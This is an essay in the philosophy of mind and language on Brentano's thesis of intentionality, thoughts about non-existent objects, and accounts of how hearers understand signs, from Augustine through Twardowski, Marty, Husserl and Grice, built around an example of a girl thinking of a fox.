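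Several recent scholars accept his denial. They say that "inexistence" and "immanent objectivity" mean only that an act has an object, and imply nothing about where the object is or what kind of being it has. They argue that Chisholm confused the object with what Brentano later called the act's "correlate". If Nora thinks of the fox, the object of her thought is the fox, while the correlate is the fox-as-thought-of, which depends on her thinking.

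Fisette agrees with these scholars about the neutral wording but rejects their conclusion that an intentional object is simply an object, such as a chair or a person. He replies that in 1874 Brentano didn't think real things could appear to us at all. He proposes instead that an act relates to its object through a content, and that something counts as an intentional object only because it depends on that content.

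The letter is weak evidence about a book published thirty-one years earlier, especially since Brentano had changed his mind in the meantime about what mental acts can have as objects. In 1874 he wrote that a mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself", and for a heard note he seems to have meant this literally. The note that Nora hears is in her hearing, and there is no second note for the hearing to be about. When she thinks of the fox, what is in the act differs from what the act is about, because her brother can think of the fox too. The passage covers both cases with one phrase, which is probably why each school can quote it.

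### Pains and moods

If every mental phenomenon has an object, pains must have objects. Sir William Hamilton thought they didn't. He said that in thinking we distinguish ourselves from what we think of, but in pleasure and pain the two are fused, and the state is "subjectively subjective". Brentano replied that this phrase contradicts itself, because there can't be a subject without an object.

His more useful reply was about what pains consist of. Suppose Nora burns her finger on the kettle. She senses a burning quality in her finger. For Brentano, that quality is a physical phenomenon, just as a note or a colour is, and it is the object of her sensation. She also hates the quality. We overlook this structure because we use the word "pain" both for the quality in the finger and for the feeling about it. On Massin's account, Brentano held that every sensation, including pain, has an object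 distinct from itself.

The burning quality can be distinct from the feeling even if it wouldn't exist unless somebody felt it. Brentano said in 1874 that notes and colours also exist only when they are sensed, and a note is still different from the hearing of it. Anyone who accepts his account of hearing therefore has little reason to reject his account of pain. A stronger objection applies to his account of sensation as a whole. Husserl thought that sensations in themselves have no objects, and become part of our perception of a house or a fox only when we interpret them. Tănăsescu argues that even within Brentano's own psychology, "direction toward an object" doesn't apply to sensations. He therefore finds two concepts of the mental in Brentano's book, a broad one that separates the mental from the physical and a narrower one.

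Moods are a harder case for Brentano's claim. Nora may wake up uneasy, and when her brother asks what she is uneasy about, she may truthfully say "nothing". The unease doesn't hurt in any particular place, and it has no particular quality that she hates. Searle concluded that undirected anxiety and elation have no object, so many mental states are directed but not all. Brentano can't reply that the unease is directed at itself, because he required every mental act to have a primary object besides itself.

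Some later defenders of Brentano's thesis reply that a mood is directed at everything in general. When Nora is uneasy, the whole morning seems threatening to her, so her unease is about the morning. This describes some moods well, but she might also feel uneasy while everything around her looks as harmless as usual. The only reason to insist that her unease then has an object is that the theory requires one. If such moods occur, directedness can't define the mental, although Nora's thought of the fox would still be directed at the fox.

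## What is the object of a thought about something that does not exist?

Suppose Nora's brother jokes that there is a thin fox with a torn ear in the yard. He has made it up and has no real animal in mind, but Nora believes him. She understands him as well as she would if he were telling the truth, and she is thinking of a fox, but no such fox exists.

Her case brings three claims into conflict, although each is plausible by itself:

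- Thinking of something is a relation between the thinker and that thing.
- A relation can hold only if both of the things it relates exist.
- People can think of things that don't exist.

If thinking is a relation, and relations need two existing things, then Nora can think only of what exists. But she can think of a fox that doesn't exist, so at least one of these claims is false. Crane takes this conflict to be the problem of intentionality as philosophers now understand it. Brentano didn't face it in 1874, because he put the object of every mental act inside the act. But Nora is worried about the neighbour's hens, and a fox that exists only in her thinking can't harm them.

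### Objects that do not exist

In *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1894), Brentano's student Twardowski moved the object of a mental act out of the mind by separating it from the act's content. The content is in the mind and lasts only as long as the act. The object is what the act is directed at, and it is usually not in the mind.

One of Twardowski's arguments concerns Salzburg, which stands on the site of the Roman town of Juvavum. A person can think of the place as Juvavum or as the birthplace of Mozart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski*, these two thoughts have the same object, so they must differ in content.

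Another argument starts from denial. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that a substance called the aether filled space. Someone who now judges, correctly, that there is no aether is rejecting something. She can't be rejecting the content of her thought, because that content exists while she is thinking, so her judgement would be false. Likewise, if Nora looks out of the window and concludes that there is no fox, she isn't denying that she had a fox in mind. Twardowski also pointed out that content and object have different properties. A golden mountain would have a size, for example, but the content of a thought doesn't.

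Twardowski blamed the confusion of content and object on the word "presented", which people apply to both, and he compared it with "painted". In *The "Presented"* (Twardowski, 1977), the English translation of the chapter on this ambiguity, he distinguishes adjectives that add a property from adjectives that change what the noun stands for. A "painted landscape" can be a stretch of country that somebody has painted, or it can be a picture, which is not a landscape. "The fox presented to Nora" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the animal she is thinking of or the content of her thought, which is not a fox.

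So far the distinction doesn't explain what Nora's object is when there is no fox. On Twardowski's view she still has one, because every thought has an object, even a thought of something contradictory, such as a round square. He therefore gave up the claim that a relation needs both its terms to exist. Michon, in *Twardowski on Content and Meaning*, traces this solution to the central role Twardowski gave content, which every thought has whether or not its object exists.

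Twardowski's arguments for distinguishing a thought's content from its object don't prove that every thought has an object. Bernard Bolzano, a Bohemian philosopher and mathematician, had already drawn the distinction in 1837 and concluded that some thoughts have a content but no object. Twardowski replied that we deny that the round square exists because it is both round and not round. The content of the thought exists, so it can't have these incompatible properties, and he concluded that an object must have them. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because we can deny that the round square exists on the grounds that it would have incompatible properties if there were one, even if nothing actually has them.

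Alexius Meinong, another of Brentano's students, worked out a general theory of such objects in a 1904 essay. He held that what an object is like doesn't depend on whether it exists. The golden mountain is golden and is a mountain, although there is no such mountain. When we truly say that it doesn't exist, he thought, we must be saying this about something. On his view, Nora's fox really is thin and has a torn ear, even though it doesn't exist.

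Bertrand Russell attacked this theory in "On Denoting" (1905) and in reviews of Meinong's work. He objected that the round square would be both round and not round, which breaks the law of contradiction. Meinong answered that the law applies only to what is actual or possible, and that nobody had ever tried to apply it to anything else. Russell then asked about the *existent* golden mountain. If the golden mountain is golden because we describe it that way, then the existent golden mountain should be existent, so there should be a mountain of gold somewhere. Meinong replied that it is existent but doesn't exist. Russell said he could see no difference between being existent and existing.

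This second objection is more damaging, because it shows that an object can't have every property we put in its description. Later followers of Meinong restrict the rule to ordinary properties, such as being golden or thin, and exclude existence. That blocks Russell's argument, but they still need a reason for the restriction beyond avoiding the objection.

Russell also offered a way to do without Meinong's objects. He analysed "The golden mountain does not exist" as a denial that exactly one thing is both golden and a mountain. The sentence is then true without there being any object that fails to exist. His method works less well for reports of thinking. If "Nora is thinking of the golden mountain" means that there is exactly one golden mountain and she is thinking of it, the report is always false. We could instead report that she believes there is exactly one golden mountain. That approach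 works for Nora and the fox, since she believes her brother, but not for somebody who is daydreaming about a mountain and doesn't believe in it.

### Thoughts with nothing at the other end

Husserl thought there was no need for non-existent objects. In the Fifth of his *Logical Investigations* (1901), he considered someone who thinks of the god Jupiter. However finely we analyse this experience, he said, we won't find Jupiter among its parts. Jupiter isn't outside the mind either, because he doesn't exist. But the act of thinking exists, and it is a thought of Jupiter. Husserl added that, to the person thinking it, this thought is no different in kind from a thought of Bismarck.

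So Husserl gave up the claim that thinking of something is a relation to it. As Crane puts Husserl's view, when the object doesn't exist there is nothing for the thinker to be related to. There is only the act with its "matter", which philosophers now usually call its content. Nora's thought would have had the same matter if her brother had been telling the truth. Husserl in effect kept the part of Twardowski's theory that the arguments support and returned to Bolzano's view that some thoughts have no object.

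By about 1904, Brentano had given up the idea that the object of a thought exists inside the mind. He set out a new view in 1911, in an appendix to a reprint of some chapters of his *Psychology*. He wrote that if one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, but if someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. He therefore doubted that thinking is strictly a relation and called it *etwas Relativliches*, something relation-like.

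He also said that thinking about a thinker resembles thinking about something that stands in a relation, because in both cases we think of one thing directly and another indirectly. If I think of a person who loves flowers, I think directly of the person and indirectly of flowers. Similarly, anyone who thinks of Nora as thinking of a fox must think directly of Nora and indirectly of a fox.

Crane objects that calling thought a "quasi-relation" without further explanation does little more than draw attention to what we wanted to understand, and that Brentano's late remarks hardly do more than state the problem.

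Kriegel (2016), in *Brentano's Mature Theory of Intentionality*, finds a more definite theory in the same appendix. He objects to the standard translation "quasi-relational" because it suggests something halfway between a relation and a non-relation. On his reading, Brentano meant that thinking looks like a relation but is really an intrinsic property, which the thinker has without being related to anything else.

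Kriegel reconstructs Brentano's argument from how we talk about relations. "Three is less than a trillion" seems to relate two numbers. Brentano didn't believe in numbers as separate things, so he took the sentence to mean that if there were a group of three and a group of a trillion, the first would be smaller than the second. In general, a straightforward claim that two things stand in a relation is true only if both exist. If one doesn't, we can truly assert only a conditional like this. But "Nora is thinking of a fox" is true as it stands, even if there is no fox. It also doesn't mean "If there were a fox, Nora would be thinking of it." That conditional might even be false, since her brother might have been too busy watching a real fox to tell her about one. So the sentence doesn't state a relation.

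A follower of Meinong would reject the premise that relations need existing terms, so the argument can't settle the dispute with him. The premise also has apparent exceptions in ordinary life, such as Nora's being descended from her great-grandmother, who no longer exists. But such cases do little to support Meinong, because her great-grandmother once existed, whereas the fox with the torn ear never did.

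If thinking of a fox is not a relation to a fox, "Nora is thinking of a fox" has to be understood in another way, and Kriegel compares three ways of rewording it. The first uses an adverb, so that Nora thinks "fox-ly", as she might think quickly. The second joins the words with hyphens, so that "thinking-of-a-fox" is a single predicate that no more involves a fox than a pineapple involves an apple. The third, which Brentano came closest to, calls Nora a "fox-thinker", one kind of thinker among others, and mentions a fox only to say which kind she is. Similarly, people describe the experience of looking at a Mondrian painting by listing its red and white rectangles, although the experience itself isn't red or rectangular.

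Kriegel concludes that when someone thinks of a fox and there is no fox, the "intentional object" is a useful fiction. Brentano similarly allowed people to say that a centaur has being as an object of thought, as he allowed them to say that the sun rises, provided they didn't take either statement literally.

Kriegel's kinds of thinker have an advantage over the hyphens. Anyone who thinks of a thin fox thinks of a fox, and this follows if thin-fox-thinkers are a subspecies of fox-thinkers, as Kriegel proposes. With the hyphens it is unclear why it should follow, since a word can appear inside a longer one without contributing its meaning, as "apple" does in "pineapple". But the natural explanation of why thin-fox-thinkers are a kind of fox-thinker is that thin foxes are foxes, and this explains a fact about thinkers by a fact about foxes. So Kriegel answers Crane's complaint only in part.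 He removes the contradiction by showing how the report about Nora can be true when there is no fox, but he doesn't say what about Nora makes her a fox-thinker rather than a hen-thinker.

Brentano may later have changed his mind. In a 1915 dictation he allowed relations with only one existing term, which would mean rejecting a different one of the three claims. Kriegel finds such a relation as hard to understand as a mass that isn't the mass of anything. He points out that Brentano published his 1911 view but not the later one, so the dictation may have been an experiment.

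### What changes if the fox is real?

The theory that thinking is never a relation has an awkward consequence when the object of thought exists. Suppose Nora's brother is telling the truth and there is a fox by the hedge. Surely her thought then has something to do with that fox. But if thinking of a fox depends only on Nora's own state, her thought seems as unconnected to the fox in the yard as it was on the theory that the object of her thought is in her mind.

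Taieb (2017), in *Intentionality and Reference*, finds an answer in Brentano's letters and manuscripts, where Brentano distinguishes intentionality from a relation that Taieb calls reference. Philosophers often confuse the two. Every mental act has intentionality, which means that it is about something, whether or not that thing exists. If the thing does exist, the thinker also stands in the relation of reference to it. In a 1908 manuscript, Brentano said that if Jupiter were real, someone thinking of him would stand in a relation of correspondence to him, but that this wouldn't be the relation we mean when we say that she thinks of him.

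Taieb gives the example of a person who sees a cup of coffee on the desk. She might be hallucinating, but her experience would seem the same to her either way. On Brentano's account, the experience is about a cup in both cases, but it refers to one only when the cup is there. This distinction resolves much of the puzzle over whether thought is a relation. People want to say that it is, because thought puts us in touch with the world, but they also want to deny it, because we can think of centaurs. Taieb replies that reference is a relation and puts us in touch with the world, while being about something need not be a relation.

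Anton Marty, usually considered the most loyal of Brentano's students, tried to explain intentionality with a single relation. *The Road to ideelle Verähnlichung* (Cesalli and Taieb, 2012) traces how he reached this view. In the 1890s Marty still believed that every mental act has an object inside the mind. By 1908 he had rejected such objects, partly because they would make every judgement true. If Nora's judgement "There is a fox" were about a fox in her mind, that fox would always be there to make it true.

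He replaced them with *ideelle Verähnlichung*, which means becoming mentally like the object. When Nora thinks of a real fox, something happens in her mind that makes her similar to the fox in a special way. She doesn't look like a fox, and her thought shares no parts with one. Marty admitted that "likeness" was only an analogy and that the relation was unlike any other.

If there is no fox, the same process takes place in her, but there is nothing for her to become like. Marty said that she then has a "relative determination", meaning that she would be like the fox if it existed. Similarly, a good portrait of a dead person still has the features that would make it resemble him if he were there. In Cesalli and Taieb's example, a person who thinks of Socrates while he is alive is actually like him, but one who thinks of him after his death is only potentially like him.

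Marty therefore gave up the claim that thinking of something is always an actual relation to it, and claimed only a possible relation. His account does well with foxes and dead philosophers but less well with the round square, because it is unclear what it would mean to resemble something that couldn't exist.

Brentano objected to this theory in a 1916 letter to Marty's student Oskar Kraus. He said that when the object exists, a second relation is added to thinking, while thinking itself remains the same relation. Taieb sides with Brentano. He argues that on Marty's theory, a hallucination of a cup would have a different structure from a perception of one even for the person who has it, and this seems false. A defender of Marty could answer that the process in the mind is the same in both cases and makes both experiences about a cup, while the likeness is only a consequence. Taieb accepts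 this defence but notes that it brings Marty close to Brentano, since the process now accounts for what the thought is about and the likeness accounts for reference.

Both philosophers rely on likeness to connect a thought with a real thing, which seems to be a mistake. Suppose that while Nora's brother is making up his fox, a thin fox with a torn ear is asleep behind the shed, where nobody has seen it. It matches Nora's thought exactly. If matching were enough, she would be thinking of that fox, but it had nothing to do with her thought. Her belief is true only by luck. If two such foxes were asleep there, likeness couldn't determine which one she had in mind. Taieb says that Brentano left almost no explanation of this similarity. His distinction doesn't depend on it, though, since reference could consist in some other relation, such as a causal one.

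### "The intentional object of a sign"

The brother's sentence is about a fox in the same loose sense as Nora's thought, so the phrase "the intentional object of a sign" raises the same difficulty. Twardowski and Meinong hold that this phrase always stands for something. When the brother is joking, the object of his sentence is a fox that doesn't exist, and Meinong would add that the fox is thin.

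Husserl would say that the phrase stands for the fox by the hedge if there is one, and for nothing if there isn't. He rejected the idea that a thought has an intentional object as well as its actual one. When the brother is joking, we can still say what his sentence means and what Nora thinks when she understands it, but there is no fox to describe.

If we extend Brentano's 1911 view from thoughts to signs, saying that a sentence has an intentional object is an indirect way of talking about the people who understand it. "The sentence has a fox as its intentional object" would mean that someone who understands the sentence is thereby thinking of a fox. For Marty, it would mean that whoever understands the sentence is like a fox in his special sense, or would be if the fox existed. Taieb's distinction lets us ask separately what the sentence is about and whether it refers to anything, so we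 can say that the joke is about a fox even though it does not refer to one.

The indirect reading is the simplest, because it lets us say that a false sentence or a joke has an intentional object without adding non-existent foxes to the world. It also makes the object of a sign depend on what somebody thinks, or would think, on understanding it. If the brother had written his joke on a note that slipped behind the fridge unread, we could still say that the note was about a fox, but we would mean that he was thinking of a fox when he wrote it, or that anyone who found and understood it would think of one.

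## What happens in a hearer who understands a sign?

If a sign's object is what someone would think of when they understand it, we need to know what understanding a sign involves. The oldest definitions in this tradition start with the person who perceives the sign. Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa, defined a sign as something that shows itself to the senses and shows "something other than itself to the mind". For example, Nora hears some sounds, and a fox comes to her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Semiotics* notes that this definition relates three things: the sign, what it is a sign of, and a mind.

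The definition covers more than speech. Augustine distinguished natural signs from given ones. Smoke is a natural sign of fire, and a footprint of the animal that left it, because they make people think of something else without anyone intending them as signs. Given signs are the ones living beings exchange to show each other their feelings, perceptions or thoughts. Tracks in the yard and her brother's sentence can both make Nora think of a fox, but only the sentence comes from a speaker.

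Augustine changed his mind about what a hearer can learn from signs. In his early dialogue *On the Teacher*, he argued that a word can't show anyone the thing it stands for and can only remind us of what we already know. His example was *sarabarae*, a rare word in the Latin Bible, which he took to mean some kind of head covering. Someone who doesn't know what *sarabarae* are won't find out by hearing the word. Later, in *On Christian Doctrine*, he held that we learn about things through signs. Nora's case suggests that both claims are partly right. She learned from her brother's sentence that there was a fox in the yard, though she couldn't have learned what a fox is from the word "fox".

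Boethius (about 480–524), whose translations and commentaries introduced medieval readers to Aristotle's logic, said that to signify is to "establish an understanding". *M&MS*, an essay on "mentally mediated meanings" in Anton Marty and his medieval predecessors, quotes his account of the process. A speaker goes from things to thoughts to words, and a hearer goes the other way. Nora's brother sees the fox, thinks of it and speaks. Nora hears his words, which give her a thought, and through that thought her mind reaches the fox.

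Peter Abelard, a twelfth-century logician, held that a word directs the hearer's mind to a likeness of the thing, but that the mind attends to the thing itself. If he is right, the hearer gets further than the thought, though one might worry that she doesn't. Aristotle remarked that a hearer pauses when someone utters a word, and Abelard explained this by saying that she fixes her mind on the concept the word has given her.

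### The hoop above the tavern

Medieval innkeepers hung a hoop of leaves outside to show that they had wine for sale. The scholastics used it as a standard example of a sign and disagreed about whether it is still a sign when nobody is looking at it.

Bonaventure, a thirteenth-century Franciscan theologian, said that a sign is related both to what it signifies and to the person it signifies it to. He considered the relation to the thing signified essential, and held that a sign always actually has it. In his view, a sign has only a standing capacity to be related to an onlooker, so a hoop used as a sign is still a sign "even if no one looks at it".

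Roger Bacon, an English Franciscan of the same period, reversed the priority. He argued that a sign is essentially a sign *to* someone, and that if nobody could conceive of anything by means of it, it wouldn't be a sign. In a passage that *M&MS* translates, he compares such a thing to a man whose only child has died. The man still exists, but he has lost the relation that made him a father. Likewise, a hoop in an empty street is still a hoop but only potentially a sign, because someone who can read it might come along.

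Bacon pointed out that words can signify things that don't exist, so a sign's relation to its object can be a mere relation of reason, like the one Hervaeus attributed to an object of thought. If the inn has sold out of wine, Bacon can still call the hoop a sign of wine to a traveller, whereas Bonaventure has to explain what the hoop is then related to.

The brother's joke has a hearer but no fox, so it fits Bacon's view. The note behind the fridge fits the view of Bonaventure, who can call it a sign without qualification. Ordinary usage supports his view, since hardly anyone would say that a road sign stops being a sign when the road is empty. But the hoop is connected with wine only by a custom among innkeepers and their customers. If everyone forgot the custom, the hoop would be a decoration, even with wine in the cellar. So the relation that Bonaventure called essential depends on people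 who could interpret the hoop, and Bacon seems to be right about that.

A fox leaves tracks whether or not anyone can read them, so Bacon concluded that tracks are signs in a less proper sense. He said that nothing is a sign without an interpreter, whereas causes and effects are related by nature alone. In a later work he removed tracks and other effects from his classification of signs.

### "Sun, moon and stars"

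Bacon also disagreed with the usual reading of Boethius, on which words signify thoughts directly and things only through those thoughts. He held that "fox" signifies foxes by convention. The word is also a natural sign that the speaker has the concept of a fox, as wet ground is a sign that it has rained, because nobody can use the word meaningfully without the concept. Nora therefore learns about both the yard and her brother from the same sentence, the first through convention and the second through a natural sign.

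Brentano's students drew a similar distinction more systematically. Liedtke (2014), in *Intention, Bedeutung und die polnische Phänomenologie*, sets out the three functions that Twardowski gave to names. Twardowski's "names" include proper names, common nouns and descriptions, so "a fox in the yard" is one. When Nora's brother uses it, the name does three things:

- It makes known that he is having a presentation, that is, that he has something before his mind.
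- It awakens a content in Nora, a way of having the fox in mind.
- It designates the fox.

Each function of a name is a means to the next. By making his own presentation known, the brother awakens a corresponding one in Nora, and the name designates an animal through the content of that presentation. In Twardowski's example, someone who says "sun, moon and stars" wants the hearer to think of the sun, the moon and the stars, as he does.

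Twardowski identified a name's meaning with the content it is supposed to awaken in the hearer, not with the object named or an act of thinking. Liedtke contrasts this with Searle's later view that a speaker's meaning consists in representing something, and exists whether or not the speaker intends to communicate it.

One difficulty is that on Twardowski's view each mental act has its own content, so the brother's content and Nora's are at best of the same kind. Brentano doubted that even this was exactly true of everyday words. In his logic lectures, quoted in *Ordinary Language Semantics* (Taieb 2019), he says that the meaning of a vague name has "a slightly different shade" for each person, and even for one person at different times. Nora may count the strip behind the shed as part of the yard when her brother doesn't. Brentano thought this vagueness useful because it lets people talk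 about things they know only roughly. The brother can say "in the yard" even if he isn't sure exactly where the fox has gone.

A theory of names is also limited because it explains how Nora comes to have a fox in mind, but not how her brother tells her that there is one.

### Thinking of the fox while listening to her brother

Husserl's First Logical Investigation (1901) describes more fully what happens in the hearer. Husserl began by distinguishing indication from expression. One thing indicates another if believing in the first gives somebody a reason to believe in the second. Knots in handkerchiefs and fossil bones are among his examples. An expression, such as a sentence, has a meaning. In conversation, a sentence both expresses and indicates. The brother's sentence expresses that there is a fox in the yard and indicates that he thinks so. Husserl called this indicating role "intimation".

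Husserl said that a hearer perceives the speaker as expressing this or that, much as we see that someone is angry. The hearer perceives this only from the outside and can be mistaken about it. Nora doesn't normally notice the intimation as a separate fact, or first conclude that her brother has a certain belief and then wonder what it is about. Her mind is directed at the fox, though she can turn her attention from the fox to her brother and ask herself whether he is joking.

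Husserl had two reasons for keeping intimation out of the meaning. First, when people talk silently to themselves, their words keep their usual meaning, even though people already know their own thoughts and don't use the words to inform themselves of them. Second, many people can assert the same theorem of geometry, and their assertions all mean the same thing although each intimates a different person's judgement. He concluded that a meaning is something many mental episodes can have in common, rather than an episode in anyone's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anton Marty* (2008), Husserl regarded meanings as timeless "species" of mental acts. This explains how Nora and her brother can share a meaning, which Twardowski's contents didn't, though anyone who dislikes timeless entities will find it hard to accept.

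When Nora understands, she hears the sounds and also performs what Husserl called a meaning-intention. This is "intention" in the technical sense, since her mind is directed at the fox through the words. In the Fifth Investigation, Husserl imagines someone who is enjoying some figures as decoration and suddenly realises that they may be writing. The figures look the same, but the person now takes them to stand for something. This doesn't require a mental picture, since people often follow algebra without picturing anything. If Nora does picture a fox, the picture will probably include details her brother never mentioned.

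Until she looks outside, her meaning-intention is "empty", because she doesn't perceive the fox. If she then sees it from the window, she experiences the animal by the hedge as the one she was thinking of. Husserl called this fulfilment. He gives a similar example in the Sixth Investigation, where a man looks into his garden and says that a blackbird is flying there. Someone who hasn't looked can understand him and, if she trusts him, make the same judgement. So a hearer can understand without fulfilment, although fulfilment can add a good deal to what she knows.

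Fulfilment can be partial, as when Nora sees only a tail disappearing behind the shed. It can also fail. If she finds only a cat under the hedge, what she sees conflicts with what she had in mind. This conflict is possible only because her thought was directed at a fox before she looked, which is a good reason to believe that an empty thought has a definite direction. But the conflict doesn't explain where the direction comes from, because the sight of a fox fulfils her thought only if it was a thought of a fox. Chisholm later based an argument about hearers on a related notion of fulfilment.

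### The judgement Nora is supposed to make

Marty thought Husserl was wrong to study meaning apart from communication. In his main work, published in 1908, Marty described deliberate speech as a special kind of action whose ultimate aim is to produce certain mental phenomena in another being. He extended Twardowski's kind of account from names to whole sentences. Someone who makes a statement, for example, aims to produce a judgement in the hearer.

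When Nora's brother tells her that there is a fox in the yard, his primary intention is that she should judge as he does. His secondary intention is to let her know that he makes this judgment himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Marty, the secondary intention is a means to the primary one. Nora takes her brother to believe that there is a fox, and because she trusts him, she believes it too.

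In the wider sense of "meaning", the statement's meaning is this purpose. In a narrower sense, it is the content of the judgement, here that the fox is in the yard. Marty distinguished statements from commands. If the brother tells Nora to shut the hens in, he makes a demand on her will, but if he tells her about the fox, he only suggests a judgement.

*M&MS* emphasises that for Marty the meaning of a name is that the hearer "should form a certain presentation", whether or not she does. Likewise, the brother's statement keeps its meaning if Nora doesn't believe it. This suggests, going slightly beyond what Marty wrote, that understanding her brother could consist in recognising which judgement he wants her to make. It can't consist in making that judgement, because Nora can understand him perfectly and still think he is joking.

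Marty noticed that understanding takes time. The first words of a sentence produce preparatory presentations in the hearer, which lead her to expect a certain kind of continuation. If the brother says, "There's a fox fur coat in the yard," Nora may think of an animal for a moment before she thinks of a coat. Marty didn't count the animal as part of the meaning, because only the finished utterance has the whole meaning. He also excluded the images in figures of speech. A hearer told that someone "swept an opinion aside" may picture a sweeping hand, which helps her grasp the meaning but isn't part of it.

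### Grice's three conditions

The British philosopher Paul Grice proposed a similar analysis in "Meaning" (1957). He first set aside what he called natural meaning, as in "Those spots mean measles", which can't be true if the patient doesn't have measles. Goodrich illustrates the contrast with the weather in *G. Bacigalupo, H. Leblanc, Anton Marty and contemporary philosophy*, a review of a collection of essays. Dark clouds may mean rain in the natural sense. But if a boy points at a wispy sky and announces rain, his pointing has non-natural meaning, and it doesn't follow that it will rain, since he may be teasing.

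On Grice's analysis, Nora's brother means that there is a fox in the yard only if:

- he intends Nora to believe that there is a fox in the yard;
- he intends her to recognise that he intends this;
- he intends her recognition to be part of her reason for believing it.

Marty's primary intention is close to Grice's condition about belief. But for Marty, the hearer's judgement is meant to match one that the speaker makes known as his own, whereas Grice's conditions don't mention the speaker's own belief.

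Grice added the condition about recognition because of cases like that of a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. The man wants to produce a belief, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because he will succeed only if the detective doesn't notice his plan. If Nora's brother pressed false paw prints into the mud, he wouldn't be telling her anything either. Marty can also exclude the paw prints, but his reason is that they don't make any of her brother's judgements known to her.

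Marty's and Grice's accounts give different results in a subtler case. Suppose the brother has seen a fox and wants Nora to know about it without appearing to tell her. He makes sure she sees him shutting up the hens early. She concludes that he believes there is a fox about, and because she trusts him, she believes it too. He has led her to share his judgement by letting her see that he makes it, which appears to meet Marty's condition. But he has hidden this aim from her, so he doesn't meet Grice's. Grice's answer is better, because the brother has let Nora find out about the fox without telling her. Marty could reply that he was chiefly interested in words, and that it is hard to tell people something in words without their noticing that you are trying to.

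To support the condition about reasons, Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife's flirtation with drawing him a picture of it. The photograph would be evidence even if the man had found it in the street. The drawing shows him nothing unless he realises that somebody drew it to tell him something. In the same way, the brother could convince Nora by opening the curtain, whatever he intended, but when he only speaks, she has to rely on him.

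According to Grice, she relies on her brother's intention, and according to Marty, on his judgement. She seems to need both, because his wanting her to believe there is a fox is a poor reason to believe it unless she assumes that he believes it himself. By the late 1960s Grice had moved closer to Marty. He considered an examination candidate who gives the date of a battle and obviously doesn't intend to teach it to the examiner. He now held that the immediate aim of a statement is to get the hearer to think that the speaker believes something, which Marty had treated as a means to the speaker's aim.

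The French philosopher François Recanati, whose essay Goodrich summarises, finds a deeper difference in how Grice and Marty treated natural signs. On his reading, Grice thought that a natural sign stops being one once the hearer recognises that someone produced it on purpose. For Marty, communication grows out of natural signs and continues to use them. Someone who weeps at her grandmother's death shows her grief naturally, but she may also let others see her tears so that they will share it. Goodrich adds the example of someone who has lost his sister in a crowd and shouts "I am here". This favours Marty, because she relies on the meaning of the words to learn that he is nearby and on the direction of the sound to learn where.

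If Grice is right, Nora has to think about her brother's mind in order to understand him. Husserl would object that she is thinking about a fox. The two claims are compatible if she can take in what her brother is doing without making it the object of her thought, which is how Husserl described intimation. But Grice also requires that she recognise an intention and treat that recognition as a reason. A three-year-old understands a sentence about a fox, but she probably doesn't think anything so complicated.

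### Stating something to no one

Marty and Grice both explained a statement's meaning by how the speaker is trying to influence a hearer. Textor (2019), in *How a statement has meaning by expressing a judgement*, develops a third account from hints in Brentano. On this account, a statement has meaning because it expresses a judgement, whether or not the speaker intends to influence anyone.

The explanation relies on a commitment that comes with judgement. If Nora's brother judges that there is a fox in the yard, he is committed to being correct, and if the yard is empty, he has made a mistake. This commitment involves no hearer. According to Textor, it enables a statement to mean a state of affairs, such as the fox's being in the yard.

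Goodrich reports an argument for this view based on the verb "claim". If the brother says, "I claim that there is a fox in the yard," Nora can later report that he claimed there was a fox. Her report is complete even though it leaves out any effect his claim had on her. Talking to oneself supports the same conclusion. If the brother is alone and mutters that there is a fox in the yard, the sentence means the same thing it would have meant if Nora had been listening.

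Marty and Grice both knew of such cases and replied that the speaker may be addressing his future self, or pretending to address someone else. This works for a diary or a shopping list. It is much less convincing for the muttering brother, who needn't be addressing anyone, and Textor's account explains his case better.

This account also makes the hearer's task simpler. Nora understands her brother if she grasps which judgement he has expressed, without having to work out what he wants from her. But jokes and lies are a problem. When the brother invents a fox, he doesn't judge that there is one, so he has no such judgement to express. One could say that he commits himself to the judgement's being correct without making it, or that his words are suited to express it whoever utters them. But then the account has to rely on convention, because his words get their meaning from how people generally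 use such words rather than from any judgement he makes.

### Two foxes

Suppose two foxes visit the yard, the thin one with the torn ear and a vixen with a white-tipped tail. Nora has seen only the vixen. Her brother sees the thin one by the hedge and calls, "The fox is back." He means the thin fox, but Nora thinks of the vixen.

Suppose that on another day a delivery has arrived, and the brother wants to say that there is a box in the yard. His tongue slips and he says "fox", so Nora thinks of a fox.

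| What settles the sign's object | "The fox is back" | "Fox" said for "box" |
|---|---|---|
| What the sign brings to the hearer's mind (Augustine's definition) | The vixen | A fox |
| The content the speaker wants to awaken (Twardowski) | The thin fox | The box |
| What the hearer should think of (Marty) | The thin fox | The box, if his aim decides; a fox, if custom does |
| The shared meaning of the words, with the circumstances (Husserl) | Whichever fox the circumstances single out | A fox |
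| What the speaker intends the hearer to recognise (Grice) | The thin fox | He meant a box, but the sentence is about a fox |
| The judgement that the statement expresses (Textor) | The thin fox | A box, if it must be his own judgement; a fox, if it is the one the words suit |

If a sentence were always about whatever it made the hearer think of, Nora could never misunderstand anyone. Augustine's definition, taken by itself, has this consequence. But he also said that the only reason for giving signs is to convey to someone else what the sign-giver has in mind. By that standard, the brother's sign has failed, because it made Nora think of the wrong fox.

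The slip of the tongue shows that the speaker can't settle everything, because the brother can't make "fox" mean a box just by wanting it to. Grice could explain this, because he distinguished what a speaker means on one occasion from what his words mean. An Open University course on meaning describes his overall view as tracing an utterance's meaning back to the speaker's mind. But he explained the standing meaning of words by what people in general intend to convey with them, and people don't generally use "fox" to convey that there is a box. He also thought that hearers use the context to decide between possible meanings. He said that a man who calls for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. Similarly, if Nora knows that her brother is expecting a delivery, she may realise that he meant "box".

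In Marty's formula, what Nora "should" think of may be either what her brother wants her to think of or what an English speaker is supposed to think of on hearing the word. Marty described meaning as the speaker's purpose, which favours the first reading, but he also said that most words owe their power to custom and tradition, which favours the second. He had little reason to choose between the readings because they almost always give the same result.

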